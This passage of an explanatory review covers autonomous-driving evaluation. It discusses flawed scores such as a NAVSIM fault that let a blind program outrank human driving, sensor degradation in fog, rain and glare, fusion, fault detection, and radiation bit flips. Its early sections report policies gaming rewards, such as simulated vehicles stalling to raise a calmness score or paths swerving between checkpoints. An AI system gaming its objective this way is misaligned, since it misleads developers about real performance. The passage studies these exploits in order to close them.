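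Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. For the proxy that covered only the merge, the best detectors, given one bad and one acceptable policy, picked out the bad one about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task.

### Situations a policy cannot tell apart

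A policy can also fail in a blind spot without gaining any reward. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a simulator that contains no ambulances. A policy trained there can't distinguish a street with an ambulance from a street without one, so the car keeps driving when it should pull over, and more training in the same simulator can't correct this.

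They call a situation, as the policy perceives it, a "blind spot" if the policy's action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to it. One bad outcome is therefore enough to prove a blind spot. Good outcomes can't rule one out, because a policy that has driven down a street a thousand times without incident may still act unacceptably when an ambulance comes.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a separate program to predict a policy's blind spots from a supervisor's feedback, so that the policy could ask for help. This can work only if the missing feature correlates with something the policy can perceive. For instance, an ambulance might be recognisable by its size. They tested the idea in two simple games, not in driving. In a version of *Flappy Bird*, a policy that never asked for help scored −316 on average, and one that always asked scored 12.7. When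 the program was trained on a supervisor's corrections of the policy's dangerous mistakes, the policy asked 14 per cent of the time and scored −125.

Expert demonstrations worked less well. In one condition, the supervisor demonstrated good play and then judged the actions on which the policy would have differed. The score fell to −373, worse than with no help, because the expert had avoided dangerous situations and the program had learned nothing about them. Recordings of careful human drivers probably lack such situations too.

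### Driving without looking

Imitation learning can produce a policy that makes little use of its cameras, because a driver's current action is usually the same as the previous one. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and the recording has ten frames per second. The correct output is to stay stopped in 299 frames and to set off in one. A network that repeats the previous action is right 99.7 per cent of the time without using the image of the light, but on the road it would never set off.

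Researchers call it causal confusion when a network treats something that accompanies an action as the cause of that action. Suppose a driver sees a pedestrian and brakes. The next few frames show the car slowing while the driver is still braking. The pedestrian caused both, but the falling speed is easier to learn from because it is a single number, while the pedestrian is a small patch in a large image. A network that relies on speed will keep braking once it has started, but it may not start when a pedestrian appears. Giving the network a longer history of the car's speed can therefore reduce its error on recordings while making it more dangerous in traffic.

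This is a shortcut the network has learned from its training data, not reward hacking. An open-loop test doesn't reveal it because the recording supplies the human driver's previous action at every step. A closed-loop test would soon expose the fault.

Open-loop scores have misled researchers in this way. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier projects, AD-MLP and BEV-Planner, which showed that planners using only the car's own motion, or no perception at all, could look competitive on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The paper's own audit found a blind driver at the top of a different benchmark, for a different reason.

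### How a blind driver beat the human

The benchmark, NAVSIM, takes a planner's path through a recorded scene and simulates the car along it. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes NAVSIM's current score, which is zero if the car collides, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or runs a traffic light. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of measures such as progress, lane keeping and comfort.

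Wei and colleagues wrote a program called Ignore-All, which drives straight ahead and aims for 54 km/h as if the road were empty. It receives no information about other road users or the route. In the NAVSIM installation they audited, Ignore-All scored 79.6 over 12,146 scenes, while a replay of what the human driver had done scored 74.0.

The error arose when the scorer calculated the car's speed from the positions along its path. In one case, the numerical routine gave a starting speed of −491 metres per second instead of about 12.5. Errors like this sent the simulated car kilometres off the road in nearly every scene. The scorer used the same routine on the human driver's path, so the simulated car also left the road when following that path.

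NAVSIM also has a forgiveness rule, under which a planner passes any check that the human driver fails. The rule is meant to avoid penalising a planner for reasonable manoeuvres that a human would also make, such as crossing a line to get around a parked lorry. But the simulated human was off the road almost every time, so the rule turned Ignore-All's failures into passes in more than 99.9 per cent of the checks on drivable area, direction and lane keeping.

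The collision check was mostly unaffected by this, but a car that has left the area has few people near it to collide with. Ignore-All's simulated path strayed by a median of 68 km and the human's by 7 km. Ignore-All failed the collision check in 4.9 per cent of scenes, compared with 10.7 per cent for the human replay, which probably explains why Ignore-All did better than the replay instead of equally well.

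Wei and colleagues then calculated the speeds by a simpler, stable method and rescored all the programs. The table includes a second blind program, which follows the road on a map but still ignores other road users, as well as the learned planner DiffusionDrive and the rule-based planner PDM-Closed.

| Driver | Score with the fault | Score with stable speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore-All | 79.6 | 13.3 |
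| Blind program that follows the map | 79.2 | 45.1 |
| Human replay | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 73.7 | 85.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 67.1 | 86.2 |

The false ranking appeared only when the numerical fault and the forgiveness rule were both present. When Wei and colleagues switched off the rule but left the fault, the human replay, PDM-Closed and Ignore-All all scored close to zero, which would have made the problem obvious. When they kept the rule and replaced the faulty routine, Ignore-All came last on a set of 450 scenes.

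The metric failed here, but no policy exploited it, because Ignore-All is a fixed program that never trained on the score. If developers used the same faulty scorer as a reward, a policy could learn that leaving the road carries almost no penalty. The planner in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, for example, learned from this score's components. Nobody knows how many published results the fault has affected, since authors seldom report which versions of the numerical libraries they used. Wei and colleagues confirmed the fault in one software configuration and do not claim that others share it. They recommend routinely testing a blind driver on any benchmark of this kind. If the blind driver wins, the benchmark can't support claims about how well planners respond to other people.

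### Closing the loopholes

Researchers have begun to correct flaws in driving scores before training on them. For one such score, Waymo has human raters grade alternative paths through a scene on a scale from 0 to 10. A planner's path receives the grade of the closest rated path, lowered if the two are too far apart (*NTR*, 2026).

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, identified two ways a policy could exploit this score. The score uses the car's position only at 3 and 5 seconds, so a path could swerve at 4 seconds and return by 5 seconds. It also uses only the best match among up to three rated paths, so a policy could learn to copy whichever highly rated path is easiest to fit in the training scenes. They do not show a policy using either exploit.

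For training, they checked the position at every second from 1 to 5. They also combined the rated paths using weights that depend only on the raters' marks, so the policy can't change the weights by moving towards one path. The table gives the best score each version reached on 100 recorded drives kept out of training.

| Training reward | Best score on held-out drives |
|---|---|
| Original | 7.99 |
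| Extra position checks only | 7.97 |
| New weighting only | 8.15 |
| Both, with the best weighting | 8.21 |

The extra position checks did not appear to improve the held-out score, but that score could not have shown a benefit. It is still Waymo's original, which uses only the positions at 3 and 5 seconds and would miss the swerve that the checks are meant to prevent. The new weighting seems to help, although the figures may be too favourable because the researchers picked each version's best point in training by its score on these same 100 drives. In another run, the training score kept rising while the held-out score fell. The researchers call this a standard sign of reward hacking, but ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples, produces the same pattern.

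Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, caught an exploit, though in simulated traffic and not in a car's own driving policy. Their model generates the other vehicles in driving simulations and lets engineers adjust how those vehicles behave. Its speed score penalises fast movement and turning, so raising the score should produce calmer traffic. An early version raised it by making vehicles stop, and about 76 per cent of them stalled. The score responded about six times as strongly as in the final version, so the early version would have looked better to anyone who checked only the score.

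Lu, Zhu and Wang therefore also measured how many vehicles stalled, how fast they moved compared with the recorded traffic, and how often they left the road. Under the same adjustment, vehicles in the final version kept about 95 per cent of their recorded speed. The two versions differed in several ways, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any single repair. The extra measures also revealed a remaining weakness. The researchers raised the score for keeping to the road by 0.61, but a direct measure of off-road driving did not improve (it changed by −0.12).

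A simpler way to keep a driving policy from scoring well by stalling is to multiply its driving score by the share of the route it completes. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* describes another benchmark, HUGSIM, that does this, so a parked car gets zero.

### Looking for reward hacking on real vehicles

None of these works documents reward hacking by a real vehicle. The experiments used simulators, games or recorded drives.

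Knox and colleagues describe a test that could help establish a real case of reward hacking. An investigator takes a drive with bad behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculates the reward for both versions. If the bad drive scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. For the tailgating that Tesla corrected in version 14.3, this would mean comparing the reward for the recorded gap with the reward for a longer one. Only Tesla has the reward function this requires, and its engineers could run the test only on drives they already recognised as bad.

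## Tests of perception and driving with degraded sensors

The policies in the simulation experiments mostly received accurate data about the traffic around them. On the road, sensors can deteriorate, sometimes within seconds, while the software continues to treat their output as complete.

### How each sensor loses information

In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) trace faults in cameras, lidar and radar to five causes: worn or broken hardware, the environment, calibration, the sensor's own software, and combinations of these.

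A camera depends on ambient light. At night few photons reach each pixel, so random noise makes up more of the image, and a longer exposure blurs moving objects. When the sun is low, pixels reach their maximum and record white regardless of what is in front of them. Fog scatters daylight into the lens and reduces contrast. Raindrops on the lens distort parts of the image, mud blocks parts of it, and individual pixels fail over the years.

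Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but each pulse has to reach an object and come back. Fog, rain and dust scatter the pulses, and droplets close to the car can produce false returns. Dirt on the sensor's window can block a wedge of the view. Laser diodes lose power as they age, which shortens the sensor's range, and failing timing electronics can drop entire frames.

Radar waves at 77 GHz are about 4 mm long, far longer than a fog droplet is wide, so fog hardly affects them. However, radar gives a coarser picture than lidar. Water or dirt on the sensor's cover weakens the signal, and reflections from nearby surfaces create ghost objects. Possenti and colleagues found much less research on radar faults than on camera and lidar faults.

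Alignment and timing errors are harder to notice because the data can look normal. A sensor knocked one degree out of alignment places an object 60 metres away about a metre to one side of its true position. In a car moving at 24 metres per second, a clock error of 50 milliseconds shifts the measured position of a stationary object by 1.2 metres. If a camera freezes and the software keeps reusing the last good frame, a car at that speed travels 12 metres in half a second while relying on an outdated but normal-looking image.

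### Fog, detection range and speed

In fog, light fades exponentially with distance. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5 per cent of the light, or of an object's contrast, remains. When visibility is 100 metres, the attenuation coefficient α is therefore about 0.03 per metre. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the return from an object at distance *d* is e<sup>−2αd</sup> times as strong as in clear air. In this fog, that is about 5 per cent at 50 metres and 0.25 per cent at 100 metres.

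Returns also weaken with distance in clear air, roughly in proportion to 1/*d*² for a surface wider than the beam. A lidar that can just detect a surface at 200 metres in clear air would detect it only up to about 48 metres away in this fog. Doubling the laser's power would extend that range by only 7 metres in the fog, compared with 83 metres in clear air.

A camera does somewhat better in daylight fog, because the light from an object crosses the fog only once. At 50 metres its image keeps about 22 per cent of the contrast. At night the camera loses this advantage, because light from the headlamps has to cross the fog twice.

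Detection range limits how fast a car can safely drive. A car at speed *v* that reacts after *t* seconds and brakes at *a* metres per second squared needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. With a detection range of 60 metres, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed is 24 metres per second (86 km/h). The car then covers 12 metres before it brakes and 48 metres while braking. If the range falls to 30 metres, the limit falls to about 16 metres per second (58 km/h). A car still travelling at 24 metres per second when it detects a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead has only 18 metres left for braking and hits the obstacle at 19 metres per second.

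Slowing down is an effective response to a degraded sensor, provided the software recognises that the sensor's range has shrunk. That range also depends on the object. A lidar that still detects a reflective number plate at 60 metres may fail to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat at 40.

### Corruption benchmarks

Researchers usually test perception on degraded data by artificially damaging the recordings in a public driving dataset. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) set the pattern for camera images, with 15 corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, digital and weather), each at five levels of severity. Developers may not train on those corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a detector handles unfamiliar damage.

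Dong and colleagues later defined 27 corruptions for cameras and lidar, covering weather, sensor noise and misalignment. They applied these to well-known driving datasets to build three benchmarks, KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, which *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes. As *RoboFusion* (2024) notes, they corrupted only the validation data, so detectors still learn from clean recordings. *Robo3D* (2023) concentrates on lidar and includes a test with fewer beams than the sensor used in training. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) tests networks that combine lidar and cameras. The 27 corruptions remain in use, for example in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026).

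These benchmarks mostly report mean average precision (mAP), which measures how completely and accurately a detector finds objects, averaged over object types. It gives a parked car at the edge of the scene the same weight as a car directly ahead. A detector can therefore lose little mAP and still miss the one object the car needs to brake for, or lose a lot of mAP on objects that don't require braking.

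Possenti and colleagues point out that public data on bad conditions mostly cover weather, with little on ageing, calibration or the sensor's internal software. They have released a toolkit with 94 artificial faults, 26 of them for radar. It can apply a fault in bursts, which matters because a loose connector or passing glare may damage only a few seconds of data.

Tests of complete planners bear more directly on safety. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested current end-to-end planners on corrupted nuScenes recordings. The table gives the percentage of planned paths that would have hit something, averaged over the next one, two and three seconds. All corruptions in the table are at the highest of five severity levels.

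| Planner | Clean | Fog | Brightness | Snow | Camera noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| DistillDrive | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Artificial snow multiplied the collision rate by between three and six. CoIRL-AD's collision rate tripled in snow, but its average distance from the human driver's path hardly changed, rising from 0.63 to 0.64 metres. A planner that had learned the shortcut of relying mainly on the car's own motion would produce this pattern.

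Errors in the car's estimate of its own position can impair driving as much as poor images do. When Fang and colleagues combined motion blur with position errors of about a metre and heading errors of about two degrees, UniAD's collision rate rose to 1.30 per cent, higher than its rate in snow.

The low percentages are partly a product of open-loop testing. In most recorded moments nobody is close enough to hit, so even a planner that sees nothing rarely collides. When *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) gave its own planner blank images, the collision rate on nuScenes was still only 1.83 per cent, compared with 0.09 per cent normally. Measured against that 1.83 per cent, UniAD's 0.97 per cent in snow is a serious decline in performance, although the two planners are not directly comparable.

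Fang and colleagues also used NAVSIM, where the surrounding traffic does not react to the simulated car. Severe camera noise lowered the scores of seven planners by 1.0 to 13.5 points out of 100. This range suggests that a planner's design and training strongly affect how well it handles noise, but a planner that handles noise well may still do poorly with mud on the camera.

### Artificial damage on a real car

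Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, corrupted the sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat while it drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars and no lane markings. They tested two driving systems. One was a small neural network that steered from camera images. The other used lidar and a conventional program that grouped the measured points into objects and planned around them. The researchers first applied each of 72 corruptions to recorded data, then road-tested those that their computer could generate fast enough.

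Results on recorded data predicted failures on the road poorly. For the camera network, the correlation between steering error on recorded data and failure rate in the car was 0.56. None of the five combinations of corruption and severity that were most harmful on recorded data was among the five most harmful on the road. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40.

Two of the lidar tests help explain the mismatch between detection losses and driving results. Randomly removing points reduced the software's detections in the recordings by about 26 per cent, yet the car completed the route at the strongest setting. Adding noise only to the points on detected objects reduced detections by 3 per cent, but the car collided at all three settings. During the lidar runs, the researchers noticed parked cars disappearing from the detections and reappearing a moment later.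 Such a gap barely changes an average over the whole drive, but while it lasts the planner may steer into the space where the parked car is.

### Artificial and real weather

Artificial damage lets researchers compare the same scene with and without the fault. Recordings from a real snowstorm differ from those of a clear day in traffic, location and many other ways, so a drop in accuracy may have several causes. This is why *MultiCorrupt* applies its corruptions to nuScenes instead of using specialised bad-weather collections. However, artificial damage may be easier or harder to handle than the real conditions it imitates.

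The simulated fog in Lambertenghi and colleagues' lidar tests may have been too harsh in some ways and too mild in others. The car could allow only 0.2 seconds per scan, but the two physics-based fog models took about half a second, so the team used a fast approximation that deletes points at random, more often at greater distances. On recorded data, detections fell to 77 per cent with the approximation, compared with 88 and 95 per cent with the physics-based models. The car collided at every setting of the approximation, which may overstate how badly it would do in fog of the intended density. However, real fog removes the weakest returns first, so a dark object can disappear completely while its surroundings still look well covered, and random deletion does not reproduce this.

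Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested the camera network in real conditions. The network completed a shortened route with artificial raindrops at the highest severity, but failed all three runs on the full route with real raindrops. The longer route may account for some of the difference, but the result suggests that passing a test with artificial raindrops does not guarantee passing one with real rain. The network also failed all three runs with mud on the windscreen and all three in sun glare, and completed one of three on a wet road.

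The researchers then trained the network further on a mixture of clean and artificially damaged images. The retrained network completed every run in all four conditions and also kept closer to the intended path in normal weather. This suggests that training on artificial damage can help with real degradation even when the imitation is crude. However, the tests covered only one street, which was also the training route, with three runs per condition. The network only steered, at a fixed low speed, so the experiment could not test whether it would brake for a pedestrian obscured by mud on the camera.

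### When a second sensor does not help

A car with cameras and lidar should be able to fall back on one when the other fails. Whether it can depends on fusion, the step at which the network combines their data. In clear weather, lidar measures distance more precisely than a camera, so a network trained to reduce its errors may learn to take distances from lidar and never become good at estimating them from images. If the lidar then fails, the cameras still work, but the network has had little practice using them alone.

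A common remedy is to switch off one sensor in a random share of the training examples. *MambaFusion* (2026) did this with a probability of 15 per cent. The trained network kept 85.2 per cent of its mAP without any cameras and 67.3 per cent without lidar, so it still depended substantially on lidar despite this training. A detection score can't establish the paper's claim that the system preserves "essential safety margins".

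Partial damage to a sensor can be worse than complete failure, because the bad data still enter the fused result. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in closed loop on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. Their driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each collision or traffic offence. All the networks used the same type of image and lidar processing.

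| How the network combines the sensors | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the damaged sensor | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser, with learned connections between the sensors | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Weights based on estimated reliability | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

A network that gave equal weight to a healthy sensor and a damaged one did no better than a network with only the damaged sensor. Scores vary by about five to seven points between runs, so the table doesn't show that it did worse. TransFuser gained a good deal from the healthy sensor, and the design by Tao and colleagues gained more. Their design estimates the reliability of each part of each sensor's view, so mud on the left side of a lens need not lower the estimate for the right side. Its advantage may be smaller with unfamiliar damage, because the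 closed-loop tests used the same set of faults as its training.

A planner can also come to depend on stored data. *PriorEye* (2026) gives a planner earlier images of the street, on the reasoning that a dirty lens cannot spoil them. When the researchers corrupted those stored images, a version that relied on them lost 19.6 per cent of its driving score, while one that could switch to a second, general-purpose memory lost 6.8 per cent.

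### Detecting degradation

Possenti and colleagues observe that robust fusion can mask the effects of a faulty sensor without identifying the sensor. A car needs to know which sensor is faulty so that it can slow down, clean the lens, warn the driver or stop. Engineers have several ways to identify it, each suited to different faults.

A soiling classifier is a network that labels the clean, blurred and blocked areas of a camera image, having been trained on images in which people marked those areas. Motion provides a further clue, because the scene moves through the image as the car drives while a patch of mud stays in place. Detection works best when the damage has a visible outline. An even film of dirt resembles mist, and darkness on an unlit road looks much like a blocked camera.

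Self-checks look for technical signs of failure, such as late or out-of-sequence frames, abnormal temperature and stuck pixels. They can also track fixed features of the scene to detect a camera slowly moving out of alignment. These checks catch frozen frames and drifting clocks, which an image classifier would miss. They are little help in detecting glare, because the camera is still working normally.

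Cross-checks compare one sensor's output with another's. If radar reports a solid object 40 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, one of them is probably wrong. It is hard to tell which, because radar produces false detections and cameras miss objects. Possenti and colleagues cite a method by Jin and colleagues that uses radar as the reference for finding faults in cameras and lidar, which works only while the radar itself is reliable. With three independent sensors, the software can accept the majority reading, but heavy spray may degrade two of them at once and leave the correct sensor in the minority.

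Tao and colleagues trained a network to estimate its own uncertainty. They damaged images and recorded where, so that the network learned to raise its uncertainty in those places. In tests with severe damage, the estimate rose to about 12 times its normal level for dirt on the lens, 37 times for a lost camera image and 58 times for a lost lidar signal, but to only 1.1 times for a colour shift. The colour shift may have been harmless, or the network may have failed to detect it. Tao and colleagues say further driving tests are needed to find out which.

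The results also show a weakness in judging sensors only relative to each other. When both sensors were damaged, the network relied less on lidar and more on the camera, even though the camera data were also getting worse. Ranking the sensors doesn't establish whether the better one is good enough. The design therefore includes a separate estimate of uncertainty for the whole planned path, which a safety controller could use to slow the car.

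Some attempts to make networks more robust could interfere with this kind of monitoring. Fang and colleagues propose adjusting a small fraction of a planner's weights as it drives, with two aims, one of which is to make the perception outputs more confident. On average, this removed 30 per cent of the increase in collision rate caused by severe camera noise. But a monitor that treats low confidence as a warning sign would have less evidence of a problem, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a confident output can still be wrong.

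The method also aims to make earlier plans agree with where the car went. In the nuScenes dataset, a human drove the car, so the comparison adds information from outside the planning system. If the car followed its own plans, much of the agreement would be automatic, and a bad plan that it followed closely would look like a good one.

### Missed faults and false alarms

All these methods need a threshold at which the car acts. Suppose that dangerous degradation occurs in one minute of driving out of 1,000, and that a monitor detects 95 per cent of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others. Over 100,000 minutes it catches 95 dangerous minutes, misses 5 and raises 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. A stricter threshold might reduce the false alarms to 50 but catch only 70 of the 100 dangerous minutes.

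The harm from each error depends on what the car does next. A supervising driver who gets a false warning every hour or two will start to ignore warnings, and a driverless taxi that stops for each false alarm will block traffic. A modest reduction in speed does much less harm. Designers can therefore set a sensitive threshold for slowing down and a stricter one for stopping or handing over control.

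They can also suppress false alarms by waiting until a fault has persisted, but the car keeps moving during the wait. At 24 metres per second, it travels 120 metres in five seconds, twice the detection range in the earlier example. If the range has fallen to 30 metres, gentle braking to the new safe speed takes about another 80 metres. Until it reaches that speed, the car is going too fast to stop for an obstacle it first detects at 30 metres. A US defect investigation has examined how promptly Tesla's cars recognise such conditions.

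### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla's driving system uses only cameras, while Waymo's also uses lidar and radar. The engineering question is whether the information from the extra sensors outweighs the complexity they add.

The first argument for cameras is that every car needs them to read traffic lights, signs and lane markings. In Tao and colleagues' simulation, the network with lidar alone often ran red lights. Cameras are also cheap, so a maker can fit them to every car and collect far more training data. Adding a second sensor means designers need a rule for when it disagrees with the camera, and a poor rule can make the second sensor useless, as the equal-weights result showed. The fog calculation also favours cameras over lidar, which loses more of its signal at 50 metres than a camera does by day. Finally, the success of further training in Lambertenghi and colleagues'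 tests suggests that the software causes some failures that seem to come from the camera's limits.

Combining different kinds of sensor can improve reliability because they fail for different physical reasons. Training cannot recover a pedestrian from camera pixels that the sun has turned white, but sunlight does not affect radar. Suppose a camera misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of night-time encounters and radar does so in 5 per cent. If the misses are independent, both sensors fail together in 0.05 per cent of encounters, one-twentieth of the camera's rate. Shared causes of failure reduce this benefit. If heavy spray defeats both sensors in 0.5 per cent of encounters, the combined miss rate is at least 0.5 per cent, so adding radar at best halves the camera's misses. Radar still provides a cross-check that a car with only cameras lacks, although overlapping cameras can check one another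 for dirt.

In direct comparisons, driving systems with several types of sensor did better than camera-only systems. In Tao and colleagues' simulation, adding an undamaged lidar to a damaged camera raised the driving score from 18.4 to 32.1 with TransFuser and to 42.6 with their own design. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tested a planner based on a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. The version with lidar and radar had smaller path errors and fewer collisions than the camera-only version in every condition, including those where the lidar was corrupted too. *MambaFusion* lost a third of its accuracy without lidar, but this is weaker evidence because a network designed to use only cameras would have learned to use them better.

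These results support adding sensors, especially for glare and darkness, if the fusion can discount bad data. They don't show how many crashes the extra sensors would prevent. The experiments used research networks with modest training data, whereas advocates of camera-only driving mainly argue that data from a very large fleet can make up for the missing sensors. Testing that claim would require driving a camera-only system and a multi-sensor system with comparable training in closed loop through the same real glare, spray and darkness, and counting the pedestrians each one failed to brake for.

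## Radiation-induced bit flips: beam tests and fault injection

A driving system with clean sensors and a well-trained network can still fail if the car's computer computes incorrectly. A flipped bit in the memory that holds the network's weights was one possible reason for missing a pedestrian on an unlit road. Natural radiation can flip bits in hardware that otherwise works properly. Neural networks are exposed to this because they occupy a lot of memory and perform billions of operations on each image.

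### How a particle flips a bit

Cosmic rays that hit the upper atmosphere set off showers of neutrons, some of which reach the ground. Nearly all of these pass through a chip without effect, but occasionally one hits the nucleus of a silicon atom, and the collision throws out charged fragments that free electrons along their path. If a memory cell collects enough of this charge, its bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, name two other causes of bit flips: alpha particles from radioactive traces in the chip's own materials, and slow neutrons that react with boron-10 in the chip.

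A particle can also hit the logic circuits that do the arithmetic and cause a brief voltage glitch. The glitch matters only if it reaches a flip-flop (a circuit that holds one bit between clock ticks) just as the flip-flop records its input. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, note that faster clocks and lower voltages have made this too common to ignore.

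Engineers call the result a soft error because the chip is undamaged. A start-up test can find a permanently defective cell because the cell keeps giving the wrong value, but a soft error disappears when the computer writes a new value to the same place. The computer overwrites an intermediate result at the next camera frame, perhaps a thirtieth of a second later. But it usually loads the network's weights once and then only reads them, so a flipped weight can affect every frame until the next reload.

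Many flips have no effect, because the program never uses the damaged value or the error disappears in later arithmetic. Others crash or freeze the program, which makes the fault obvious. The most worrying outcome is silent data corruption, where the program finishes normally but gives a wrong result with no error signal.

### What one flip does to a number

Many networks store numbers in 32-bit floating point, which uses one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for a fraction. The value is

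±(1 + fraction) × 2<sup>exponent − 127</sup>.

The number 0.5 has a fraction of zero and an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits.

| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup> |

The top exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, which includes most network weights. Flipping it multiplies a number below 1 by 2<sup>128</sup>, turns 1 into infinity, and turns a number between 1 and 2 into "not a number" (NaN), a code for an undefined result that makes every sum containing it NaN too. In numbers of 2 or more the bit is already 1, so flipping it shrinks them to almost zero.

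An 8-bit signed integer ranges from −128 to 127. If each step stands for 1/64, the computer stores 0.5 as 32. The worst bit flip turns 32 into −96, which stands for −1.5. That is a large error for a weight, but no single flip can change the number by more than 128 steps.

### The 10 FIT target

Engineers measure failure rates in FIT, the number of failures per billion hours of operation. ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its limit is 10 FIT for the most critical functions, called ASIL D, and 100 FIT for levels B and C (Texas Instruments, 2020). Tyagi and colleagues give airbags and antilock brakes as examples of level D.

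A million vehicles driving one hour a day accumulate 365 million hours a year. At 10 FIT, they would have about 3.7 such failures a year. The limit covers all random hardware failures, including those from worn-out parts, so bit flips can account for only part of it.

Unprotected memory far exceeds this limit. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021) uses a raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit for 16-nanometre chips. The network that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues tested has 31 million parameters of 32 bits each, or about 1,000 megabits. If a car held them all in such memory, they would have a raw error rate of about 20,000 FIT. The million vehicles would then have about 7,500 flips a year. To meet the limit, all but one in 2,000 of these flips would have to be harmless or caught.

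Estimates of the raw rate vary so widely that a safety calculation needs measurements from the particular chip. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite a flip probability for on-chip memory that works out to about 4,800 FIT per megabit, more than 200 times the other figure. At that rate, only about one flip in 480,000 could be allowed to cause harm.

### Neutron-beam tests

Researchers can measure a chip's sensitivity to radiation by running it in the beam of a particle accelerator. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) tested two NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), the Tesla K40 and the newer V100, at laboratories in Britain and the United States. The beam delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, with energies similar to those of atmospheric neutrons. At sea level, about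 13 such neutrons reach each square centimetre per hour, so the beam was nearly a billion times as intense.

Even so, fewer than one run in 1,000 produced an error. This made it unlikely that two particles had upset the same run, so the researchers could scale the results down to natural radiation. A monitoring program restarted the software when it stopped responding, and a remotely controlled switch cut the power when the whole computer froze.

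The GPUs ran networks that classify images or find objects in them. The researchers compared each output with one from an undisturbed run and counted an error as critical if it changed a classification or detection, for example by making the network miss a pedestrian. They also tested the effect of error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra check bits with each group of data bits. The common version can correct one flipped bit in a group and detect two. The table gives the percentage of the object detectors' silent errors that were critical.

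| Detector and processor | ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 on K40 | 8 | 61 |
| Faster R-CNN on K40 | 5 | 25 |
| YOLOv3 on V100, 16-bit numbers | not tested | 21 |
| YOLOv3 on V100, 32-bit numbers | not tested | 27 |

The share of errors that were critical rose from 8 to 61 per cent because ECC mainly removed errors that would not have changed a detection, not because it caused harm. But Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that ECC did little to reduce the number of critical errors, because many began in circuits it doesn't protect.

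A GPU runs calculations in groups of 32, and a particle that upsets the circuit scheduling a group can corrupt all 32 results. Matrix multiplication accounts for 70 to 86 per cent of the operations in these networks. In most cases, a single particle damaged several numbers in the resulting matrix, often a whole rectangular block. ECC cannot repair such a block, because the numbers were already wrong when the GPU stored them.

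Crashes and freezes were more common than silent errors in every configuration. ECC made crashes and freezes up to 30 per cent more frequent on the K40, because it stops the program when it finds two flipped bits that it can't correct. A car that uses ECC therefore needs a way to keep driving safely, or to stop, while its main computer restarts.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues published only relative error rates, to protect commercially sensitive information, so we cannot compare them with the 10 FIT limit. The processors were also built for data centres, and an automotive chip may behave differently.

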